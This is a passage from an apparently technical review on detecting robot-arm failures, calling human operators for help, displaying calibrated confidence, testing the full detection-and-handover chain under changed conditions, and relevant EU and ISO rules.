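A warning is useful for a takeover only if it leaves the operator enough time to respond. The response time includes the wait, the transmission of images and commands, and the time to understand the scene and act. Suppose that of the 40 justified calls, 15 come less than 5 seconds before the failure, 15 come 5 to 30 seconds before it, and 10 come earlier. An operator who always responds within 5 seconds can use 25 of them. If the response takes 30 seconds, only 10 are useful, and the 95 false calls remain. An engineer should therefore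 measure the share of failures that a detector catches at least one response time in advance, because a ROC-AUC computed over whole attempts doesn't show this.

Switching to a stronger policy is much quicker than handing control to a person. *AEGIS* keeps both policies in memory, so the larger one can take over within ten steps, or half a second at LIBERO's 50 milliseconds per step. But a bottle that is already slipping may fall sooner than that, in which case only a fast controller on the robot can help.

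The robot can also gain time by moving to a safe state before it calls for help. Once the bottle is on the table, a two-minute wait delays the work but won't break the bottle. If the robot can reach such a state before the failure occurs, the call has no deadline.

### Remote assistance for driverless vehicles

Driverless vehicles are the best-documented example of robots calling people for help. The US Department of Transportation's Volpe Center distinguishes *remote driving*, in which a person performs the driving task, from *remote assistance*, in which the vehicle keeps control and a person helps with decisions or route planning. In early 2026, seven companies described their practice in letters to US senator Edward Markey. These self-reported accounts leave out many of the figures needed to compare the companies.

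The vehicle normally starts a request for help. Aurora (2026) writes that its driverless trucks send a request in certain situations, such as an unusual road closure. Waymo's agents wait in a pool, answer a request from one car and then return, rather than watching particular cars. Tesla's passengers can also ask for help.

Remote help for self-driving cars is mostly suited to unfamiliar scenes. When a Motional car meets unusual traffic controls, it stops and sends a person the situation and a proposed plan. The person approves the plan or suggests another path, and the car then checks whether the manoeuvre is safe at that moment. Vehicles from Aurora, May Mobility, Nuro, Waymo and Zoox can likewise refuse advice. This protects against a suggestion that was right when the person saw the images but is wrong by the time it arrives.

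What happens during the wait varies:

| Company | While waiting, or if no help comes |
|---|---|
| Waymo | The car keeps making its own decisions, and usually resolves the question before a person answers |
| Motional | The car stays stopped in a low-risk position, and staff may drive out to it |
| Aurora | If nobody responds, the truck carries out a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway |
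| Nuro | If the connection fails completely, the vehicle brings itself to a safe state |

Waymo's approach of asking for help early and continuing in the meantime would also suit a robot arm. The arm could ask about the rack while it is still reaching for the bottle, and withdraw the question if a better view makes it unnecessary.

Direct control by a person is rare. Tesla allows it as a last resort, starting from a standstill and at no more than 10 miles per hour. Waymo has a tool that moves a stopped car onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 miles per hour, but reports that nobody has used it outside training.

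Transmission is only a small part of the response time. Waymo reports a median one-way delay of 150 milliseconds to its US centres and 250 milliseconds to those abroad, while getting from request to advice takes "a matter of seconds" on average. That is fast enough for a question about a blocked lane but too slow to prevent a collision, and Waymo leaves collision avoidance to the car.

Waymo (2026) reports about 70 human agents on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000, or about 43 vehicles per agent. The number of active cars per agent is lower, because some of the fleet is always parked or charging. The company's 400,000 weekly rides come to about 34 per agent-hour. If a request took an agent 20 seconds and agents spent half their time on requests, they could handle between two and three requests per ride. The staffing level is therefore consistent with cars asking for help often or hardly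 ever, and Waymo keeps the actual frequency confidential.

Senator Markey's office (2026) asked each company 14 questions, including how often people intervene. In a letter of 31 March, the office called the industry "deeply opaque" about its reliance on human operators and asked the federal road-safety agency, NHTSA, to investigate. In August, SAE International published industry guidance, *AVSC Best Practice for ADS Remote Assistance Training and Human Factors* (2026), on how companies should train and assess remote assistants.

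New rules in Texas will require robotaxi companies to hold a licence and have an emergency response plan, after robotaxis blocked first responders (EMS1, *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents*, 2026).

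## Showing confidence so that an operator can use it

When a robot calls for help, the operator often has only seconds to decide whether to let it continue. If the screen shows the robot's chance of success, the operator can compare that number with a threshold. But the operator usually also has some information that the robot lacks, and combining it with the displayed number can lead to bad decisions even if the number is perfectly calibrated.

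### When the operator notices something the cameras miss

Suppose an operator watches 200 attempts to put the wine bottle on the rack. The screen shows an 80% chance of success for 100 of them and 90% for the other 100. Both numbers are calibrated, so 20 attempts in the first group and 10 in the second fail. The operator looks at the bottle before each attempt and is either worried or calm.

| Displayed chance | Operator | Attempts | Failures | Actual success rate |
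|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | Worried | 40 | 10 | 75% |
| 80% | Calm | 60 | 10 | 83% |
| 90% | Worried | 10 | 6 | 40% |
| 90% | Calm | 90 | 4 | 96% |

When the robot's confidence is 80%, the operator is mostly worried about something the robot has already taken into account, such as an awkward angle. At 90%, the operator is usually worried because the glass is wet, which the robot's cameras don't show.

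Suppose each failure counts as a loss of 10, each takeover counts as a loss of 3, and takeovers always succeed. The operator should then take over when the chance of failure exceeds 30%, which happens only when the operator is worried and the screen shows 90%. The total loss is 270 under this rule, 290 if the operator takes over whenever they are worried, and 300 if they never take over.

To get the cost down to 270, a worried operator would have to step in at a 90% chance of success but let the robot continue at 80%. Few people would do that, because a higher chance of success seems like a reason to leave the robot alone. An operator who follows that reasoning consistently can't get the cost below 290.

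Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, prove that this problem can arise even if the machine's confidence equals the true probability given all the data it receives. To rule it out, the confidence must also be *human-aligned*: if the person and the machine are both at least as confident in one group of cases as in another, the success rate must be at least as high too. With h for the person's confidence, b for the machine's, and Y = 1 for success, the worst violation is

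max [P(Y = 1 | b, h) − P(Y = 1 | b′, h′)], where b ≤ b′ and h ≤ h′.

In the table, it is 0.75 − 0.40 = 0.35. If there is no violation, some consistent rule gives the best possible decisions, and when violations are small, the loss from following a consistent rule is small.

Their remedy is *multicalibration*, which here means calibrating the machine's confidence separately for each level of the person's confidence. The operator first records "worried" or "calm", and the screen then shows 75%, 83%, 40% or 96%. Taking over whenever the number is below 70% now gives the lowest cost, 270.

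This would be hard to do with a real robot. When the operator takes over, nobody finds out whether the robot would have succeeded, so engineers need test runs in which operators record their worry but let the robot continue, perhaps with a plastic bottle. The most important cases are also rare: only 10 of the 200 attempts combine a worried operator with a displayed confidence of 90%, so the 40% has a standard error of about 15 percentage points. Reducing that to 5 points would take almost 2,000 attempts.

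The operator also has to answer before seeing the robot's confidence. *As Confidence Aligns* (2025) examines how people's confidence in their own judgement can shift towards the confidence an AI displays. An operator who sees 90% first may dismiss a justified worry about the wet glass.

### How much alignment helps in practice

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez tested their theory on existing data from 471 people, who judged paintings, sarcasm, photographs of cities and people's incomes with advice from an AI. The advice improved people's ROC-AUC on all four tasks, but they outperformed the AI only on the city photographs, where the AI's confidence was best aligned with their own.

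Four tasks are weak evidence, and the individual results fit the theory less well. The income task had the worst violation, 0.30, yet people with advice scored only 0.1 percentage points below the AI. On the paintings, where the worst violation was 0.06, they scored 4.7 points below the AI.

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025) then ran a controlled experiment, reported in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, in which 703 people played a card game. In each of 24 rounds, participants saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed the colour of a card drawn at random from the pile. They then saw the AI's confidence that the card was red and could change their guess. The AI was perfectly calibrated in three groups, but the researchers varied its alignment by biasing which cards the participants saw.

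The worst violation was 0.20 in the least aligned group and 0.06 and 0.10 in the other two. When participants first chose the less likely colour, those in the two better-aligned groups switched to the more likely one at least 15 percentage points more often than those in the least aligned group. But the groups also saw different selections of cards, so alignment may not explain the whole difference.

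A fourth group, which gives a fairer test of the remedy, saw cards selected in the same way as the least aligned group's, but with AI confidence that the researchers had multicalibrated. This reduced the worst violation from 0.20 to 0.12 and improved the final guesses by only about 2 percentage points. Alignment seems to matter, but adding it afterwards has brought only a small benefit so far.

### Relying on the number without deciding better

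People respond to displayed confidence. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, asked 72 people to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, then let them switch to a model's answer. Some also saw a message that the model was right "N times out of 10" on similar people. These participants switched more often when the model's confidence was above 80%, while those who saw no confidence relied on the model about equally at every level.

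Yet showing the confidence didn't significantly improve the accuracy of the final predictions. Participants were right 65% of the time on their own and the model 75%, but the same cases were difficult for both, so people couldn't improve on the model's predictions when its confidence was low. A second experiment added a chart of how each attribute affected the prediction, which improved neither reliance nor accuracy, though only nine people saw the chart.

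An operator who sees only the robot's own camera images may add little. A second camera angle or a reading from the wrist force sensor would give the operator a better chance of catching the robot's mistakes.

An early robot experiment also found that behaviour can change without any change in trust. In *Impact of robot failures and feedback on real-time trust*, Desai, Kaniarasu and colleagues (2013) measured trust while people guided a robot whose reliability changed during the run. Twelve participants received no information about the robot's confidence, while 16 received it as feedback. Yanco's *Designing Robots for Humans* reports that the feedback made no difference to trust, but operators divided control between themselves and the robot more effectively. It also increased their workload and made them switch modes more often. The groups' average ages were 37 and 22, so the feedback may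 not account for all of these differences.

In *How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates*, Sheidlower, Huang and colleagues (2026) showed 112 people real test results from robots with general-purpose policies, including OpenVLA. For each of 16 household tasks, participants saw some combination of an estimated success rate, a likely failure, and the same information for a similar task. They then rated their confidence in the robot and watched a video of it succeeding or failing.

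Of the four kinds of information, only the estimated success rate improved participants' predictions, which were then right 61.9% of the time. That is a modest result, because the robots succeeded in about 66% of attempts on average, so always predicting success would have done slightly better. (The researchers counted a neutral answer as a prediction of failure, which may have lowered the score.)

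Participants may also have been more confident than the displayed estimates justified. When they were most confident that the robot would succeed, the displayed estimate averaged only about 76%. These estimates were measured success rates, so a real robot's less accurate estimates would probably mislead people more.

### Robots that hand over control

*SPIRIT* (2026) tests a flying robot with an arm that people operate remotely. The robot helps guide the arm towards a valve, and turns this guidance off when its perception is too uncertain. A headset display and forces in the hand controller indicate the robot's confidence and who has control. When the researchers disrupted its perception, all 15 participants still grasped the valve, compared with 6 of 15 when the faulty guidance stayed on. Average completion time fell from 335 to 78 seconds.

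Most of that benefit probably comes from removing the faulty guidance, which the researchers simulated by shaking it ten times a second. Participants rated the displays as helpful, but the experiment did not test handing back control without them.

*REALM* (Hagenow and Shah, 2025) uses lights near the gripper to show which kind of help the robot needs. The software samples 50 possible movements from the policy, estimates how much uncertainty would remain after each kind of help, and penalizes help that takes more effort. If the samples form two separate paths, for instance, the operator can choose between them with a single button press.

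| Light | What the operator does |
|---|---|
| White | Nothing |
| Red | Chooses the left or right path |
| Yellow | Corrects one direction of movement, usually a rotation |
| Green | Steers the arm and gripper |

Ten people used *REALM* and a system that always asked them to steer. All of them completed the task with both, but *REALM* took significantly less time and input, and seven preferred it. The robot had no camera, so only the person could see where the workpiece was. This is the ideal case for asking a person, and a robot with good cameras may benefit less.

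Neither robot used a VLA. *Assistron* (2026) combines a VLA with joystick control and halves the time users spend actively steering, but it tests shared control, not a confidence display. The evidence on how a displayed probability affects reliance therefore comes mainly from card games, income predictions and videos of robots, where a slow or wrong answer causes no damage.

### What each format keeps and loses

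| Format | Example | Keeps | Loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage | 82% | The exact value | Which event it refers to, and how much data supports it |
| Frequency | 18 of 100 similar attempts failed | The value and the cases behind it | Small differences, if rounded to tenths |
| Traffic light | Amber | Speed of reading | Differences within a colour |
| Set of options | Rack or cupboard | The plausible alternatives | Which of them is more likely |
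| Highlighted image region | An outline around the slot in the rack | Where to look | How likely a failure is |
| Sentence | "The bottle may tip because the slot is partly hidden" | The cause and the consequence | The probability, unless the sentence includes it |

Frequencies are easy to understand, but "out of 10" is too coarse for a reliable robot. Zhang and colleagues rounded to the nearest tenth, so a confidence of 96% became "10 times out of 10". In the earlier cost example, calling the operator was worthwhile when the chance of failure was above 5.6%, so the display has to distinguish 4 failures in 100 from 8.

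Colour bands can hide the same difference. If green means at least a 90% chance of success, it covers failure chances of both 1% and 9%, even though the operator should let the robot continue at 1% and intervene at 9%. An engineer can avoid this by placing the boundary where the right action changes, but must then move it whenever the consequences of failure or intervention change, for example when the robot switches from glass to plastic bottles.

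Words introduce another error because people translate them back into numbers differently. Suppose the screen shows "probably" for a calibrated 75%, and operators are supposed to take over when confidence is below 70%. An operator who reads "probably" as 60% will take over unnecessarily, while one who reads it as 85% will let the robot continue.

Sets of options have better experimental support. In a preregistered randomised trial, Cresswell, Sui and colleagues found that people were more accurate with conformal sets, which grow when the model is uncertain, than with fixed-size sets that had the same coverage (*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, 2024). This doesn't show that a set is better than a percentage. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) points out that there is no single best way for a person to use a set, because the set alone doesn't determine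 which option to choose.

The best set therefore depends on who is choosing from it. *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (2025) compares two people: an expert who always recognises the right option if it is in the set, and a guesser who picks from the set at random. With three options and 90% coverage, the expert is right 90% of the time and the guesser 30%. With two options and 80% coverage, the expert drops to 80% and the guesser rises to 40%. Someone who has told the robot to put the bottle away knows whether they meant the rack or the cupboard, so a larger set suits them. A remote operator who has to guess what that person meant may do better to use a smaller set or ask them.

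### Over-reliance and disuse

Even with a well-designed display, operators can come to over-rely on a robot, accepting its actions when checking them would be worthwhile. An operator who sees no failures in 100 attempts may conclude that checking is pointless, but a robot that fails on 1% of attempts has a 37% chance of completing 100 without a failure.

*Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) considers excessive trust after many routine handovers the most important case, and notes that single-session studies can't detect it. It recommends that users experience the robot's limits in their first sessions. For the wine bottle, an operator could watch a wet plastic bottle slip while the screen shows a 90% chance of success, and learn that their own observations still matter when the displayed confidence is high.

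Disuse is the opposite problem, in which people ignore useful warnings or stop using the robot. *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025) reports that people became less willing to give a robot work after as few as two errors. In *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026), the number of failures had no significant effect on trust once the analysis controlled for trust before the latest failure. The findings are compatible because earlier failures may already have lowered that trust. Both studies concern robots that fail at a task, so they are only indirect evidence about false alarms.

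Operators may also ignore warnings that are worth answering. In the earlier detector example, only 30% of calls came before a real failure. Answering them was still worthwhile, because a 30% chance of breaking the bottle is far above the 5.6% at which a call becomes worthwhile, but an operator might reasonably consider the detector unreliable. Training should explain why such warnings deserve an answer, and the screen could show how many recent warnings were justified.

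Yanco recommends giving feedback only when the robot is failing, which would reduce the extra workload. But then an operator can't tell whether a blank screen means the robot is confident, the monitor has crashed or the connection has failed. A small indicator that the monitor is still running solves this without demanding much attention. The operator also needs a stop button that works at all times, because a confident robot won't signal for help, even if it has failed to detect that a bottle is wet.

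### A handover message for the wine bottle

Suppose the arm is holding the bottle securely above the table, but part of the rack is hidden from its camera. The robot stops and sends a live picture with the uncertain slot outlined, together with this message:

> **The bottle may tip over and break when I put it on the rack.** I can't see part of the slot. In tests, 18 of 100 similar attempts failed. Should I **continue**, **let you take over**, or **put it on the table**? If you don't answer within **20 seconds**, I'll put it on the table.

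The message starts with the consequence because that determines how urgent the call is. Sheidlower and colleagues asked 14 people who had watched a robot in person what else they wanted to know, and one asked whether a failure would "damage anything or anyone". The message also gives the cause so that the operator knows to look at the slot, which a second camera may show clearly.

The 18 failures must come from 100 attempts in which the robot continued without help under similar conditions. Including attempts that an operator rescued would make continuing look safer than it is. With 100 attempts, the standard error is about 4 percentage points, so showing "18.3%" would overstate the precision. If the engineers have recorded operators' own judgements for enough attempts, the operator can first enter whether the slot looks clear and then see the failure rate for that answer.

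The countdown has to start when the robot stops, not when the message appears on the screen. If the call waits in a queue for 15 seconds, the operator should see 5 seconds remaining. Putting the bottle down is a safe default here because the arm has a firm grip and a clear path to the table. If the bottle were slipping, there would be no time for a countdown.

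## Testing the whole chain, including under changed conditions

A well-calibrated probe, a sensible planner and an attentive operator can still work badly together. The probe may warn 10 seconds before a failure when the operator needs 30, or the planner may use a threshold from an older version of the policy. Engineers therefore have to test the parts separately and then together, on tasks and in conditions new to the robot. None of the experiments described so far does all of this.

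### A test procedure

1. Write down the event, the response and the costs before collecting data. For the wine bottle, the event could be that the bottle falls or breaks before five seconds after release, and the response could be to stop and call the operator. Anyone who sets the costs after seeing the results can easily pick a flattering threshold.
2. Divide the data by task first and by attempt second. Some tasks supply attempts for training, calibration and testing, and the others supply attempts for testing only. Nobody should use the held-out tasks to choose a threshold or a setting.
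3. Test the signal with the response switched off. The robot finishes every attempt, preferably with a plastic bottle, so that no intervention hides the outcome. The software only records when it would have raised the alarm.
4. Test the planner by replaying recorded confidence values, then by giving it the true success rates. If it still chooses badly with the true rates, the fault is in the planner.
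5. Test the operators with a known mix of real failures and false alarms. Measure their response time, the share of failures they prevent and the share of good attempts they spoil.
6. Run the complete chain, and compare it with the same robot without a monitor, with a constant predictor and with random calls at the same rate.

Multiplying the results of the separate tests gives the expected result of the joint test. If the detector warns in time for 60% of failures and operators prevent 90% of those, the chain should prevent 54%. If the chain prevents only 40%, the parts are interfering with each other, perhaps because false alarms slow the operators down.

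To show why the comparisons matter, the table assumes 1,000 attempts, 100 of which would fail, and uses the earlier costs of 100 for a failure and 5 for a call. The detector flags 60 of the failures and 40 of the successes. The constant predictor gives every attempt a 10% chance of failure, which is above the 5.6% at which a call is worthwhile, so it triggers a call every time.

| Rule | Calls | Unneeded calls | Failures prevented | Failures that still happen | Total cost |
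|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 10,000 |
| Random calls | 100 | 90 | 9 | 91 | 9,600 |
| Constant predictor | 1,000 | 900 | 90 | 10 | 6,000 |
| Detector | 100 | 40 | 54 | 46 | 5,100 |

The detector halves the cost compared with having no monitor, but its cost is only 15% lower than the constant predictor's. If it caught 40 failures instead of 60, with the same false alarms, the cost would be 6,800, and calling the operator every time would cost less, provided the operator had time for the calls. Calling at random is a useful comparison because an interruption can help whatever its timing, as the random hand-overs in *AEGIS* did.

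Of the 46 failures that still happen, the detector missed 40 and caught 6 that the operators then failed to prevent. A perfect detector would raise the number of prevented failures from 54 to 90, while perfect operators would raise it only to 60, so this team should work on the detector.

The engineer can count prevented failures by ignoring a random half of the alarms during the test. If 60% of the attempts that trigger an alarm fail when the robot continues and 6% fail when the operator responds, the operator's response prevents 54 failures per 100 alarms.

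### When the failure began

Warning time also has to be measured, which requires knowing when each failure began. For *FailureSpot*, Ma, Liu and Zhu (2026) reviewed 1,500 LIBERO-10 rollouts frame by frame, 500 from each of three policies. They marked when the robot first clearly departed from the task, for instance by missing an object or getting stuck. If the robot recovered and succeeded, they also marked the recovery.

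Such labels take a lot of work, so their method uses few of them:

1. Compute a rough failure score for every step from the policy's commands. The score combines the disagreement between successive chunks with the size of the planned and executed movements.
2. Train a small probe on the policy's hidden states to predict this score.
3. Find the rollouts where the probe is least certain, measured by the average entropy of its predictions.
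4. Have a person label those rollouts step by step, and train the probe further on them.

Training data came from only three of the ten tasks. People labelled 15% of the rollouts from those tasks, about 22 per policy. The other seven tasks served only for testing. The table gives the ROC-AUC of the simpler of two probes for telling failing steps from normal ones.

| Policy | Seen tasks | Unseen tasks | Best other method, unseen tasks |
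|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 0.953 | 0.905 | 0.766 |
| π0-FAST | 0.812 | 0.858 | 0.839 |
| OpenVLA | 0.745 | 0.630 | 0.677 |

With π0, the probe's performance dropped only slightly on new tasks, and it did much better than the alternatives. With OpenVLA, it did worse than *SAFE*, and its ROC-AUC for whole attempts on unseen tasks was at chance level (0.503). Ma and colleagues suggest that this may be because OpenVLA doesn't produce overlapping chunks.

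The choice of rollouts to label made a large difference. For π0 on unseen tasks, labelling random rollouts lowered the result from 0.905 to 0.783, and also skipping the rough scores lowered it to 0.618. The rough scores alone did worse than chance, at 0.307, possibly because higher scores are supposed to indicate failure, but a stuck arm hardly moves and so may score low.

Scoring individual steps may make all these methods look better than they are. LIBERO stops successful rollouts early, so late steps come mostly from failed rollouts, and a method could score well just by tracking elapsed time. The study doesn't include a baseline that predicts failure from elapsed time alone.

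The evidence on warning time is also weaker than it looks. At the threshold with the best balanced accuracy, the average alarm came before the average start of failure. But that threshold was the best one for the unseen tasks, and a deployed system can't know it in advance. The average can also be early when many alarms are late. If half of the alarms come 10 seconds early and the other half 8 seconds late, the average alarm is one second early even though half come too late to be useful.

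Podolinsky and colleagues count each failure separately. Their measure is the share of failures flagged by the time they begin, averaged over false-alarm rates from 0% to 40%. Random alarms would score about 20% at most. They also vary how much the held-out tasks differ from the training tasks:

| What the test holds out | Seen tasks | Unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Individual tasks | 67.9% | 40.2% |
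| Combinations of familiar skills, objects and positions | 67.0% | 47.0% |
| A whole skill, such as pushing a button | 67.8% | 39.0% |
| One of eight tasks on a real arm | 47.6% | 25.8% |

The first three rows come from simulation. On new tasks, the probe's score fell by 30% to 46%, and on the real arm it ended up only slightly above that of random alarms. An engineer who tests only on familiar tasks would miss most of this loss.

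The same study rebuilt FailureSpot from its description because no code was public. The rebuilt version scored only 20% to 26% on the unseen simulated tasks in the first three rows. It worked with a different policy, GR00T N1.7, so this isn't a strict replication, but it suggests that the good results with π0 may not carry over.

### Changed scenes and rephrased instructions

When conditions change, a detector can become worse at ranking failures above successes, its threshold can stop fitting, or both. Lee and Har set thresholds on 50 successful rollouts from unchanged LIBERO scenes and kept them when objects were moved. On the Spatial tasks, the entropy of sampled gripper positions still ranked failures well, with a ROC-AUC of 0.837, but its balanced accuracy was only 0.628, where 0.5 is chance. A new threshold might improve the balanced accuracy.

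The paper's own method, which perturbs the policy's weights, scored 0.961 and 0.902 on the same tasks. When objects moved in the Object tasks, its scores fell to 0.640 and 0.613. No threshold can compensate for ranking this weak, and testing under one kind of change evidently can't replace testing on another task set.

One remedy is to include changed conditions in the data. *SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) does this with *contrast sets*, small changes to a scene or instruction that leave the task the same. An extra object may appear on the table, or "pick up the black bowl" may become "lift the black bowl". The robot then attempts the task again, and the new rollout gets its own label because the change may turn a success into a failure.

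The team added these rollouts to the training data of a *SAFE* probe, to the calibration data for its alarm band, or to both. To keep near-copies out of the simulated training data, they rejected any rollout whose gripper path was too close to that of one they already had. They then tested the detectors under other changes:

- In simulation, the original data came from LIBERO-Spatial and the test used 2,406 rollouts per policy from LIBERO-Plus. π0 succeeded in 64.3% of them and OpenVLA in 28.8%.
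- On a real Franka arm, the test included new objects and tasks, clutter, different lighting and different starting positions. The calibration data were scarce. For π0 there were 14 successes from the original conditions and 9 from contrast sets.

The table shows the F1 score, 2PR/(P + R), where P is the share of alarms that are correct and R is the share of failures caught. Each value is an average over nominal false-alarm rates from 10% to 90%.

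| Detector | π0, simulated | OpenVLA, simulated | π0, real | π0-FAST, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always predict failure | 0.527 | 0.831 | 0.732 | 0.765 |
| *SAFE* | 0.713 | 0.859 | 0.409 | 0.748 |
| Contrast sets in training | 0.752 | 0.869 | 0.584 | 0.811 |
| Contrast sets in calibration | 0.737 | 0.863 | 0.448 | 0.753 |
| Contrast sets in both | 0.753 | 0.873 | 0.541 | 0.805 |

Contrast sets improved on *SAFE* in every column, but for π0 on the real arm, a rule that always predicts failure had a higher F1 score than every detector. About 58% of those test attempts failed, so the rule has a precision of 0.58 and a recall of 1. The rule would be useless to an operator, but it shows why F1 scores should be compared with a simple baseline. The detectors also did poorly at false-alarm rates an operator might accept. At a nominal rate of 10%, using contrast sets in both places raised the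 F1 score for π0 on the real arm from 0.169 to only 0.303.

Rajaprakash and colleagues also report a ROC-AUC, which rose from 0.327 to 0.447 for π0 in simulation and from 0.263 to 0.381 on the real arm. They measured the area under only the part of the curve that their thresholds reached, and a rule that always predicts failure gets 0. A value below 0.5 therefore doesn't mean worse than chance, and these values aren't comparable with those from other studies.

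The comparison has no test under the original conditions, so it is unclear how much of the damage from changed conditions the method repairs. Part of the gain may also come from having more data. For π0 in simulation, contrast sets raised the number of failures in the training data from 16 to 31, and adding 15 ordinary failures might have helped too.

Varying the lighting, table colour and grammar as well generally gave worse results than adding only extra objects and simple rephrasing. Training in simulation was more useful. A probe trained that way and calibrated on real contrast sets reached an F1 score of 0.523 on the real arm, compared with 0.478 for one trained and calibrated on the smaller set of real data.

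The team acknowledges that contrast sets don't restore the conformal guarantee under arbitrary changes. At best the guarantee covers the mixture used for calibration, so a robot that meets only changed scenes can still raise far more false alarms than the target allows. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* also relies on an observation rather than a guarantee when it applies its thresholds to unseen tasks, namely that the scores of successful attempts looked similar on seen and unseen tasks.

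### How much evidence is enough

Small tests leave room for large errors even when nothing changes. Uncertainty-aware policy steering, the system that chooses between acting, asking and calling for a takeover, used 80 calibration cases, a target of 85% and the 69th smallest score as its threshold. Across possible calibration sets, the actual coverage of such a threshold follows a beta distribution with parameters 69 and 12. Its mean is 85.2% and its standard deviation is

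√(0.852 × 0.148/82) ≈ 0.039,

or about 4 percentage points. A test with 40 cases adds a standard error of

√(0.85 × 0.15/40) ≈ 0.056,

or nearly 6 points. Together they give about 7 points, so a method that works exactly as designed could easily score anywhere from 71% to 99%. The 36 correct responses in 40 cup attempts are consistent with a true rate as low as 76%. Getting the first standard deviation down to 1 point would take about 1,300 calibration cases.

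Rare hazards need more data still. Suppose the monitor misses none of 300 independent hazardous trials. If its true miss rate were 1%, the probability of this result would be

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049.

The test therefore supports only the claim that the miss rate is below 1%, with 95% confidence. The same claim requires 473 trials if there is one miss and 628 if there are two. Only hazardous trials count towards these numbers. If one ordinary attempt in 20 involves a hazard, the engineer needs about 6,000 attempts to collect 300 hazardous trials.

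The trials must also be independent. Suppose the 300 trials use ten bottles, 30 times each, and the outcomes with any one bottle have a correlation of 0.1. A standard correction then gives

300/(1 + 29 × 0.1) ≈ 77

effective trials, which support a miss rate below only about 4%. The same applies to held-out tasks. If detection rates differ between tasks with a standard deviation of 15 points, an average over seven tasks has a standard error of almost 6 points, however often the robot attempts each one.

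Testing the complete chain takes many attempts for similar reasons. In the cost example, the detector and operators lower the failure rate from 10% to 4.6%. The engineer needs about 360 attempts with the monitor and 360 without to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. Running both versions from the same starting states can reduce this number.

It helps if the calibration method can report that the data are insufficient. Podolinsky and colleagues use *Learn-then-Test*, which checks each possible threshold against a maximum false-alarm rate and a minimum share of failures caught before they begin. It accepts a threshold only if the observed counts would be very unlikely if the threshold missed either target. If no threshold passes, it returns none.

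This happened in 4 to 7 of 14 simulated runs, depending on the target, even though each run had 66 to 90 successes and 92 to 120 failures for calibration. The real arm had only 12 to 14 successes. If the true false-alarm rate were 30%, the probability of seeing no false alarms in 14 successes would be 0.7¹⁴, or 0.7%. The method required this probability to be at most 0.25%, because it searches many thresholds. To certify a false-alarm rate of 10%, it would need at least 57 successes with no false alarms.

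Whenever the method returned a threshold, that threshold met both targets on new attempts at seen tasks. Ordinary conformal prediction met the false-alarm target in only 57% to 71% of runs. This is consistent with its guarantee, which applies only to the average over calibration sets. An engineer with just one calibration set may reasonably prefer the stricter guarantee.

The two targets also give a lower bound on the share of alarms that are correct. The reported bounds range from 58% to 71%, but flagging every attempt would reach the lower value, because 58% of the rollouts in this dataset were failures. A guarantee of 65% at that failure rate falls to about 13% if only 10% of attempts fail.

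### What forces a new calibration

| Change | What it can invalidate | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New policy version | Hidden states, success rates and types of failure | Probe training, calibration and the joint test |
| New or moved camera | The inputs to the policy, probe and world model | Signal test and calibration |
| New set of objects | The mix of easy and hard cases | Calibration, separately for the new objects |
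| New safety filter or planner setting | The states that the robot visits | Calibration with the filter and planner running |
| New operators or display | Response time and the share of failures prevented | Operator test and the threshold for calling |

The safety filter is the easiest of these to overlook, because neither the policy nor the scene has changed.

The computing takes little time or money. The probe of Podolinsky and colleagues trains in 6.8 seconds on one graphics card, and each recalibration takes under 2 milliseconds. They had a language model label the videos for less than $50 in total, though a person should check a sample of such labels. Running new attempts takes much longer. If each attempt takes two minutes, including the reset, 100 attempts take more than three hours.

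Some changes, such as a lens slowly getting dirty, come without notice. An engineer can watch for them by letting the robot finish some low-risk attempts regardless of alarms. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, 60 successful attempts should produce about three false alarms. Eight or more would occur by chance only about 1% of the time and would justify a new calibration. Adaptive conformal inference can adjust the alarm threshold in the meantime, but it can't repair a score that no longer separates failures from successes.

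### What standards and law ask for

European law is changing in stages. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 amended the AI Act to remove machinery from the part that applies directly to high-risk products.

| Date | What takes effect |
|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | The amendments to the AI Act |
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation, which replaces the Machinery Directive |
| 2 December 2027 | The AI Act's requirements for high-risk uses listed in its Annex III |
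| 2 August 2028 | The same requirements for AI in certain regulated products, and the date by which equivalent rules for machinery must apply |

TÜV NORD's *Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* explains that there is no period in which manufacturers can choose between the old and new rules. The regulation applies to any robot arm placed on the market from 20 January 2027, while the directive still applies up to the day before.

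Article 14 of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system can understand its capacities and limits, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, interpret its output correctly, and override or stop it. It doesn't mention calibration or confidence estimates, but it implies both, because an operator can't correctly interpret "82%" without knowing which event it refers to and how often estimates of 82% have been right.

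The European Commission must add health and safety requirements to the Machinery Regulation that reflect Article 14 and the other high-risk requirements, rather than Article 14 applying to machinery directly. These will cover AI that counts as high-risk because it is a safety component of a machine or is itself a machine. A confidence estimate that determines whether a robot arm stops for a person could well be covered, but one that only prompts a question may not be. Until machinery has its own AI standards, manufacturers can use those written for the AI Act to show that they comply.

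The introduction to the amending regulation lists "unpredictable model behaviour" and "poor robustness or accuracy" among the risks specific to AI, which is the closest the regulation comes to naming uncertainty. The regulation does not set an acceptable calibration error or a minimum number of test attempts.

ISO 10218, a voluntary standard revised in 2025, sets safety requirements for industrial robots and the cells they work in. If a learned model's confidence can only tighten a limit that the engineer has already justified, the safety argument can rest on that fixed limit. UL 4600, a voluntary standard for autonomous products, calls for a safety case, which is a structured argument with evidence that the product is acceptably safe. That evidence could include the results of a chain test, along with the number of attempts and the conditions they covered.

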